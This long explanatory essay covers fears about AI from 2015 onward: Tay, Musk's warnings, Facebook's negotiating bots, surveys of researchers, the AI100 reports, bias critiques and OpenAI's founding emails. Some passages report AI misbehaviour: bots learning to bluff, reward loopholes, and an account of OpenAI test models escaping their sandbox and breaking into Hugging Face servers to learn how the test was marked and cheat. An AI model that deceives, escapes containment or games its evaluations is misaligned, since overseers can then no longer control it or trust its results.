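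*Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile, Until it Turned into a Racist* (Ingram, 2016) covered the affair for Fortune the day after Tay's launch. Motherboard called Tay the "Hitler-loving AI of all our nightmares". One journalist called it AI at its very worst and "only the beginning", according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The reports were right about what Tay had posted, but they misleadingly suggested that a mind had formed opinions, when a program had been reproducing and recombining what people fed it.

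Tay is a better example of the fear of prejudiced software than of the fear of losing control, because Microsoft could switch it off and the program did nothing to prevent it. But it illustrated Wiener's point about speed, because it was posting to a large audience faster than its makers could react. On 30 March it came back online and posted about taking drugs before Microsoft removed it again. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter presented this as a planned return after repairs, but according to Wikipedia, Microsoft had released the bot by accident while testing it. The bot had not escaped, but Microsoft's failure to keep it offline for a week was not reassuring.

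### Musk, the governors and Zuckerberg

On 15 July 2017, Musk took questions at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He first asked some of the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017). Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, then asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs.

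Musk began his answer, in the transcript at e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, by calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He gave two arguments for regulating it early. The first was that governments usually set up a regulator only after years of accidents and public outcry. Society can survive that delay with cars, aircraft or bad food, but Musk thought it could be fatal with AI. The second was that companies could not slow down on their own. A firm that paused to check its system would fall behind a competitor that didn't, and its shareholders would ask why. Only a regulator could make everybody pause together. If he was right, voluntary promises by individual companies would be worth little when they were most needed.

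He supported the warning only by saying that he had seen the most advanced AI, without describing any of it. He also did not separate the fear of mass unemployment from the fear of machines beyond control. He predicted that robots would do everything better than people, admitted that he did not know what to do about it, and called this "the scariest problem", which could refer to either fear.

The headlines about Elon Musk's speech were accurate. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization’*, quoted him on the day of the speech and reported his call for government action. WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) reported his warning and the question about jobs. In this case the alarm came from Musk's speech, and reporters passed it on to a much larger audience.

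Eight days later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered viewers' questions live. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), one viewer had just watched an interview in which Musk said that AI was his largest fear for the future. Zuckerberg said that he was really optimistic and that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were pretty irresponsible. On 25 July, Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". The same day, Zuckerberg mentioned a prize that a Facebook paper had won at a computer vision conference (Fortune, 2017).

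*Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) opened with the words "Popcorn, please", and the exchange did offer little more than entertainment. Zuckerberg was talking about improvements to people's lives in the next five to ten years, and Musk about a danger to civilisation at some unspecified time, so both could have been right. Neither answered the other's reasons, so readers could only choose which man to trust.

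### The chatbots that invented a language

A few days after the quarrel, news sites around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI system because it had invented its own language. *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI* (McKay, 2017) lists headlines such as "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language" and "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?".

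The research behind them was about dividing books, hats and balls. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, gave two programs a pool of five to seven items and told each program privately what each item was worth to it. The whole pool was worth 10 points to each program. The programs exchanged messages in English and then reported the deal, and both scored zero if their reports differed. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

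So the researchers added reinforcement learning. After each practice conversation, they compared the program's score with its recent average and adjusted the network so that words from successful conversations became more likely. If the average was 6 and the score was 8, for example, the last word got the full difference of 2 as credit. The credit shrank by 5 per cent with each step back, so a word ten places earlier got 2 × 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.2. The calculation didn't depend on whether the words were good English. If an odd phrase came before a good deal, and the other program responded to it usefully, training made that phrase more common. When the researchers trained both programs at once, the two drifted away from English, and in one exchange that the press reprinted, a program repeated the words "to me" over and over.

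The fault was the same as with the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. The designers wanted good deals negotiated in English, but had rewarded only good deals. They corrected it by training one program at a time against a fixed partner that imitated people, and by adding a round of practice on human conversations after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The corrected programs wrote English well enough that few of the people who negotiated with them noticed they were machines. Even the strongest version was not a formidable opponent. It averaged 4.6 points against people's 4.2, and 43 per cent of its negotiations with them ended without a deal.

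The drift from English takes up one sentence in the paper's description of the training method. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". But he said the team had stopped the experiments in which the programs misused English, so "shut down" had a thin basis. His colleague Dhruv Batra objected, in a post quoted by Business Standard, that by this standard every researcher who stops a job on a computer is shutting down AI. The Independent put the shutdown in its headline, but its article explained that nobody at Facebook had been afraid of the results.

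The phrase about a private language came from Facebook itself, which wrote in its announcement of 14 June that the programs had "developed their own language for negotiating". Some of the corrections also went too far. Snopes called the programs' inventions easy to decipher, although Lewis told the same site that they were hard for people to understand. Batra had suggested only how such a code might work, for instance by repeating a word five times to ask for five of an item.

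The first reports were calm. The news agency AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) appeared on the day of the announcement and did not treat the experiment as dangerous. Two days later, Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) picked up an Atlantic article about the drift in the bots' language and described it as promising for poets. Later coverage was more alarming, though nothing new had happened at Facebook. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017) traces how the story spread. On 14 July the design site Co.Design published some of the garbled conversation and asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. On 29 July the website Inquisitr reused that conversation and compared the case to Skynet. Tech Times took the story from Inquisitr, the Indian news agency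 IANS took it from Tech Times, and most of the Indian press took it from IANS, which wrongly placed the incident a few days after the Musk–Zuckerberg quarrel. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reports that in Britain the Mirror, The Sun, The Independent and The Telegraph all ran alarming versions on 1 August.

Snopes thought it was probably no coincidence that the story took off in the same month as Musk's warning. IANS explicitly linked the two, though nobody can show that the story would have died without the warning. Programs that invented languages were not new. In March 2017, researchers at OpenAI, the laboratory Musk had helped to found, described programs they had deliberately set up to develop a language.

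Other journalists corrected the story almost at once. McKay's Gizmodo article appeared on 31 July, and a BBC report, reprinted in Citi 97.3 FM's *The ‘creepy Facebook AI’ story that captivated the media* (2017), came out the next day. But the false version was still circulating four years later, when Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) checked social media posts that presented it as recent news.

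The paper also described bluffing, which was a better reason to worry than the garbled English, since that came from a gap in the reward and disappeared once the researchers closed it. Before replying, the more advanced programs generated ten possible messages, simulated how the conversation might continue five times for each, and sent the one with the best average score. Sometimes that message asked for an item that was worth nothing to the program, which could later give the item up as if making a concession. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The bluffing came from a planning method that was working as they intended, and it could be used on people. AFP had mentioned the bluffing in June.

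### Did the coverage create the fear?

There is little sign that press coverage spread alarm. Pollsters had already found plenty of worry in 2015, before any of these three episodes, and the poll with the highest figure came out three months before Musk spoke to the governors. People who had heard more about AI were no more worried than the rest. But no pollster questioned the same people before and after one of these stories, so a short-lived effect could have gone unnoticed. The press had also been reporting Hawking's and Musk's warnings since 2014, and those warnings may have influenced even the early polls.

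The case that journalists amplified famous people is much stronger. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traces the idea of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018 to a series of warnings by celebrities whose knowledge of AI was questionable. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos singles out Hawking and Musk and argues that they also influenced discussion of AI policy. In the British study, 12 per cent of all articles on AI mentioned Musk, although some of those must have been about his cars. A speaker's lack of expertise does not make an argument wrong, and Russell, who was an expert, made much the same argument. But a billionaire telling governors that civilisation is at risk gives a reporter far more to write about than a research agenda on how to keep machines correctable, which helps to explain what became news.

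Most of the time, though, the press was promoting products. Chuan and colleagues found that 65 per cent of American articles cited someone from business and 29 per cent a scientist. A third of the British articles relied mainly on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government. Technology companies therefore had more say than anyone else in how newspapers described AI, and apart from the frightening stories, the coverage suited them well. Facebook hardly reacted to the worst of those stories. Newslaundry found no official statement from the company in the first week of August 2017. A spokesperson did tell eWeek, for its article *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that the researchers had not set out to study an invented language, but the public rebuttal came from Batra, on his own Facebook page.

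## What did AI researchers and their critics make of the fear?

Newspapers quoted so few scientists that most readers in 2016 had no good way to find out whether the people who built AI systems shared Musk's fear. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked several hundred of them.

### What the researchers expected

A team from Oxford, Yale and the research group AI Impacts wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about it. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, soon after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, 352 people (21 per cent) replied. Most worked at universities and about a fifth in industry.

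The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the chance that this would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10 per cent after 9 years and 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061. Respondents disagreed widely. The average reached 50 per cent after 30 years among those who had taken their first degree in Asia, and after 74 years among those who had taken it in North America. Respondents' seniority and how often their work had been cited made no detectable difference.

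The wording of the question moved the dates even more. The team asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that for any job, somebody could build a machine to do it better and more cheaply than a person. This should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because a machine that beats people at every task also beats them at every job. But its 50 per cent point came after 122 years, 77 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence.

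The form of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, while others gave the chance for a fixed year. Both answers describe the same curve. After allowing for region, gender and seniority, Grace and colleagues estimated that naming a year lowered the natural logarithm of the waiting time by 0.34, which would shorten a forecast of 45 years to about 32. That estimate is shaky, but the team saw similar effects in all their prediction questions. Most of the experts seem to have thought such machines possible, and few thought them close, but their average answer depended too much on phrasing to be a settled forecast.

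The respondents also assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answers were 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 for good, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad and 5 for "extremely bad", a category that gave human extinction as its example. So at least half of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent or higher. But, as in the public polls, respondents were not told how the catastrophe would come about.

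Other questions dealt more directly with loss of control. The team showed respondents an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, though only 5 per cent ranked it among the most important in the field. Asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, 63 per cent rated it below other problems in AI. Yet 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12 per cent wanted less. Many researchers evidently thought that somebody should work on safety, but not necessarily them or not necessarily yet. A technology company that consulted its own researchers in 2016 would probably have heard similar advice, which could justify a modest research budget but hardly a pause in AI development.

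Four in five people did not reply, so the sample could have been unrepresentative. Those who replied had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for those who did not, and had been cited less. This probably didn't affect the forecast dates much, since seniority did not predict them. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which both wanted more safety research, helped to pay for the survey. Katja Grace, who led it, later answered such doubts in *FAQ* with evidence from a larger round in 2023. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster, 5 per cent, as everybody else. This makes it unlikely that worried people had inflated the result by replying more often. But the number may still not mean much, since somebody unused to probabilities may write 5 per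 cent for anything that seems very unlikely. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

### Ten years later

The survey also covered 32 narrower achievements. Respondents gave AI an even chance of writing simple Python programs by about 2024 and a good high-school history essay by about 2026. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could already make a decent attempt at both.

In mathematics, the researchers' forecast was out by decades. They expected that machines would not routinely prove theorems worth publishing in the best journals until about 2060. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites mathematical work by an OpenAI model, which the company released on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) counted solutions or progress on 372 problems. The work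 did not fully meet the 2016 wording, which also required the machine to think of the theorems itself, because people had supplied the problems.

Folding laundry, by contrast, has taken longer than respondents expected. They thought a robot would probably match a clothing-shop employee by early 2022. According to Prothom Alo's *গণিত অলিম্পিয়াডের প্রশ্নের সমাধান করলেও এনালগ ঘড়ির সময় বলতে পারে না এআই*, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts robots' success rate at 12 per cent for real household tasks, compared with 89.4 per cent in software simulations. The 12 per cent figure covers housework in general, but it gives little reason to expect robots to take over laundry folding soon.

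Researchers expected too much of robots and far too little of software that works with words and symbols. The mistake has persisted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Results published after the survey closed suggested that these forecasts were much too low. As with Go, underestimating software left people less time to prepare than they had expected.

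Grace's team has repeated the survey three times. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the expected date for high-level machine intelligence had barely moved at first, from 2061 to 2059. Then ChatGPT came out, and by October 2023 the date was 2047. AI Impacts found that the date by which researchers expected a machine to write a bestselling novel had moved from about 2049 to about 2030. The latest round, from December 2024, gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The odd gap between the dates for tasks and jobs remains, with full automation of jobs still not expected until 2098.

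Concern has grown as the dates have come closer. In the 2024 round, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent the year before, and 72 per cent of respondents wanted more safety research. But they split almost evenly on whether faster, slower or unchanged progress would make them most optimistic. More of them were seriously concerned about false information (83 per cent) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys used different questions, so the difference between their results does not measure a change in opinion.

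Like the public, AI researchers will give a worrying answer to a direct question about catastrophe, but few bring it up themselves. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 7 per cent jobs. Grace objects that only 4 per cent of the people invited to that survey replied. Even with a perfect sample, these results would be compatible with researchers' worrying answers to direct questions, because a person can think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still spend most days worrying about something else.

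### Was it too early to worry?

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known dismissal of the fear. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. The comparison implies that the danger is remote and that people cannot do useful work on a problem before they know what form it will take.

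Supporters of safety research had already accepted that the danger might be remote. Two of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to start early because they thought the research and international coordination would take several decades, as with climate change. Russell later objected to comparing the danger to overpopulation on Mars, since companies were spending heavily on building human-level AI. He thought their work was more like planning to move everybody to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

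A better question was whether early work could be useful, because there is no case for starting early if nobody can do anything yet. Ng's position was reasonable in 2015, but it became weaker in 2016, when researchers at Google and OpenAI described control problems they could study in ordinary systems.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought the fear rested on a misunderstanding of what AI systems could do. He argued that people saw a machine perform well at one task and credited it with the general competence a human would need to do the same. Someone who plays Go brilliantly almost certainly knows what a game is and could explain the rules to a child, but AlphaGo had neither ability. In 2014 Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In 2017 he added that superintelligent machines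 would not arrive suddenly in a world otherwise like the present one, because people would first meet many less capable machines and learn how to handle them.

Brooks was right about AlphaGo, and heeding his warning would have improved much of the coverage of Facebook's chatbots. He had much less evidence for his confidence about the next few hundred years. Gradual progress helps only if early machines reveal the faults of later ones and the people in charge respond in time. Bostrom had argued that a machine might behave well while it was weak, which would hide such faults.

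Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, raised a different objection in a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He said that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but has no plans of its own. Etzioni saw no reason to think that greater intelligence alone would give a machine a will.

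However, Russell's argument doesn't require the machine to have a will. The robot vacuum cleaner locks the door on its owner only because doing so helps it collect dirt. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because people hadn't heard this argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21 per cent of the 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to avoid shutdown. The experts who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least worried. This doesn't prove that learning about them changes minds, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

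Events in July 2026 gave some support to both sides. Two OpenAI models got out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models, as Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports. Nobody had told them to do this. Two outside organisations investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 copies, or agents, had taken part, mainly to learn how the test was marked so that they could cheat, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. OpenAI had deliberately built these systems to act by themselves, so Etzioni was right that autonomy is something extra. But the aim of getting a good mark was enough to make them break out, without any malice or wish for freedom.

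### A poll of eighty fellows

Etzioni also tried to settle the matter with a poll. In March 2016 the AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long records of important work in AI. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never.

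He published the result in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, eight days before the Partnership on AI was announced, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. In the survey, 92.5 per cent had answered that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive, and he reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

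Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who was also working on Grace's survey, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive and had inferred from the answers that respondents did not consider it a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni's reasoning therefore implied that Russell did not think AI was dangerous, although he was one of the best-known people warning about it.

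They added that an equally fair headline would have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They also denied that 25 years was a sensible limit for concern, since people worry about climate change even though its worst effects are further off than that. Etzioni had argued that gloomy predictions neglect the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors. They compared this argument to telling engineers not to study reactor meltdowns because nuclear power might one day be cheap.

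Etzioni had criticised Bostrom for relying on an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which collected opinions from four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Dafoe and Russell showed that the dates in the two surveys agreed. More than half of the highly cited researchers in the older survey had put even human-level AI more than 25 years away, so it was unsurprising that most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed said the same of superintelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, reported that a more detailed comparison had reached the same result.

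Unlike Etzioni, Bostrom had asked about harm. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. But Grace's larger survey supports their claim, with median answers of 10 per cent for a bad outcome and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one, which add up to about the same level.

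On 2 November, Etzioni replied in a friendly tone. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the step from "not soon" to "not a threat", which was the whole basis of his headline and which Dafoe and Russell were right to reject. Still, the poll showed that almost none of the fellows expected superintelligence soon, which newspaper readers that summer might not have guessed. Etzioni had also shown concern for safety in 1994, when he co-wrote a paper on how to stop software agents from harming people.

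### Stanford's verdicts in 2016 and 2026

AI100, the century-long study that Horvitz had persuaded Stanford to host, published its first report in September 2016. According to AI100, a new panel of researchers answers the same set of questions every five years. Brooks and Etzioni were both on the first panel, so its report did not independently confirm their views.

The panel considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care, policing and work. It chose not to give credence to the singularity and found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity. It wrote that a race of superhuman robots was neither on the horizon nor probably even possible. Russell responded to this remark in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He was surprised that AI researchers would claim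 such machines could not exist. He overstated their claim, since the panel had written "probably". But the remark was out of line with the field, as only a quarter of the fellows had answered "never" in Etzioni's own poll that spring.

The panel also called attempts to regulate AI in general misguided, because AI has no clear definition and the risks of a self-driving car have little in common with those of a program that reads X-rays. This is a good argument against one set of rules for everything containing AI, but a weak one against rules for a particular danger, such as the loss of control that Musk feared. The panel did want governments to hire more people who understood the technology. It also warned that a society that met AI mainly with fear and suspicion would slow its development or drive it underground, and so hinder work on making it safe. Horvitz had raised a similar worry in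 his framing memo two years before.

The third report, from a panel led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, came out on 10 November 2026, and the tone had changed. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main conclusions, including that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The panel named cybersecurity as one area where powerful systems might cause real harm. None of the 12 conclusions predicts a singularity. On regulation, the panel now complained that governance is fragmented and that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security, with little agreement between countries. Infobae reports that the panel wanted societies to treat the direction of AI as a collective choice.

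The new panel admitted that, even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be. In its conclusion, it mentioned science fiction and also wrote that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. By then, some critics had been arguing for a decade that science-fiction fears competed with these concerns.

### A distraction from present harm?

In May 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a program that helped courts judge how likely defendants were to commit further crimes. The reporters obtained its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of the white defendants who did not reoffend.

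The company that made COMPAS replied that its scores were fair, because a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever a defendant's race. The company and its critics could both be right. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 out of 100 in another. In both groups the program identifies 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of its warnings are correct. In the first group, 30 of the 50 warnings are correct, and the other 20 go to people who do not reoffend, or 40 per cent of the 50 such people. In the second, 12 of the 20 warnings are correct, and the other 8 go to people who do not reoffend, or 10 per cent of the 80 such people. The warnings are equally reliable in both groups, but a person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to get one in the first group as in the second.

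Nobody had lost control of COMPAS, and the courts could have stopped using it at any time. In The New York Times in June 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that worry about an existential threat from superintelligence was a distraction from this sort of harm, which AI was already causing. She added that the loudest voices in the debate belonged to affluent white men, for whom the main threat from AI might be a machine that could overpower them. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made a related case in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, published that September. Her examples included a schoolteacher in Washington who lost her job over a score that nobody could properly explain to her.

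Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google, organised a meeting called AI Now in July 2016 on the social and economic effects of AI over the next five to ten years. In 2017 they turned it into a research institute at New York University. That year the institute recommended that public agencies in areas such as criminal justice and welfare stop using AI systems that outsiders could not inspect. Both women thought the public was worrying about the wrong thing, and their employers were two of the companies that founded the Partnership on AI.

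If the critics were right, the fear of runaway machines might even have been convenient for the companies. They could promise to control a machine that did not exist at no immediate cost, whereas testing programs already on the market for bias would cost money and might reveal something that customers or courts would want to know about.

The usual answer is that the two concerns share causes. COMPAS and the robot vacuum cleaner both did what their designers had asked for, and both went wrong because of what the designers had left out. A neural network is also hard to predict if nobody can work out how it reaches its answers, whether it is sorting loan applications or running a power station. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the division into two camps a mistake. Outside audits, better testing and the right to demand an explanation would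 help with both concerns.

The overlap has limits. A test for racial bias would not reveal whether a system was likely to resist being switched off. Nor would an off switch have helped the defendants in Broward County, because the courts there did not want to switch the system off. Common causes also don't stop people from competing for the same money and legislators' time. Critics were still making this complaint years later. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports it in connection with Grace's 2023 survey, which critics accused of promoting the idea of an existential threat through the framing of its questions.

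Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it was already causing, such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about various dangers. If the distraction argument were correct, people who read about catastrophe should have become less concerned about present harms than people who did not.

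The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms, which concerned them much more overall. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the argument, which holds that people can only worry a fixed amount, so fear of superintelligence leaves them less worried about present harms.

However, reading a few headlines in an online survey is a weaker exposure than hearing years of warnings from Hawking and Musk. Crawford had also complained about who dominated the debate. People can worry about both prejudiced software and runaway machines, but an official with one day for hearings on AI has to choose which witnesses to call.

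## Was OpenAI founded out of fear of losing control?

Most people who worried about AI in these years wrote about it, answered surveys or funded research, but Musk also helped start a laboratory, OpenAI. He founded it in December 2015 with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; the engineer Greg Brockman; the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever; and several others. Musk left in 2018 and later sued. The lawsuit made many of the founders' private messages public, so anyone can compare them with the founders' public statements, which is rarely possible with a technology company.

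Two fears recur in the messages: that people would lose control of the machine, and that the wrong person would have full control of it. Making machines more obedient helps with the first fear but not the second, because an obedient machine would also be useful to a bad owner.

OpenAI (2024) published the first few emails in March of that year to rebut Musk's claims. OpenAI (2024) published a fuller selection in December, and more came out at the trial in April and May 2026. The U.S. District Court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits by three o'clock each day, but they had first chosen which messages to put in evidence. The founders may have discussed losing control of AI at length in emails that helped neither side. The released messages are still better evidence than the testimony, because most of them predate the lawsuit by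 years.

### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the message from the court file. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and researchers would earn start-up-like pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

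Altman presumably thought AI might be dangerous, or he wouldn't have asked about stopping it. But within two sentences he moved from whether people should build it to who should, without explaining why nobody could stop it, whether anybody could slow it down, or what was wrong with Google. He was also asking for help from Musk, a rich man who had called AI perhaps the biggest existential threat seven months earlier. The message is therefore better evidence of what Altman expected to persuade Musk than of what he feared himself.

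In June Altman sent Musk a plan for the lab, published in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology. If it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers' rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would remove some conflicts of interest. He also suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the lab was running, and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

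This plan had only one sentence on safety and no method for ensuring it, but it covered ownership with a list of names and a pay scheme. Altman was more specific about safety in October, when he suggested a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and he wanted researchers' contracts to refer to that rule.

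The second key is the clearest sign in the 2015 messages that fear of the technology itself shaped the design of the lab. It would prevent any one person from releasing a system alone. But it would do nothing about a system that went wrong during testing, when the machine in Russell's argument would already have reason to resist correction. In his reply to the November proposal, Musk did not address the safety clause. He objected to the lab's ties to Y Combinator and thought a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

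Musk expressed both fears in another email that month. He wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief", even if that meant less time for Tesla and SpaceX. He also suggested naming the lab Freemind, to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The phrase refers to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else.

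In its gentler public announcement on 11 December, OpenAI promised to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, free from the need to make money. Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talent. He had also insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because he thought the $100 million Altman and Brockman had in mind would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

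Fear of the technology made the project seem urgent, but the founders set out to build general AI before Google because they did not trust Google to own it. If they had feared only loss of control, they could have paid for more safety research, as Musk had done that January with his $10 million.

### DeepMind's objection

Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk. He had seen the founders praising open-source AI in interviews, and he warned that giving the technology away was very dangerous and would not solve the safety problem. He linked to a blog post, and Sutskever explained its reasoning to Musk and the others. The post argued that if an AI system can improve itself very quickly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with more computers than anyone else to build an unsafe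 one.

Sutskever didn't dispute this. He replied that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. He said the word "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. Musk answered "Yup".

The two fears called for opposite policies. Spreading the technology widely would guard against a single owner, but if people couldn't control the machine, every extra copy would be another chance of disaster. The founders privately accepted that the danger of an unsafe machine would eventually outweigh the benefits of openness, so fear of losing control did change their plan, but only for a later date. Their picture of DeepMind also fits poorly with the fact that Hassabis raised the safety objection, though he had an interest in the answer because OpenAI was recruiting from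 the same small group of researchers.

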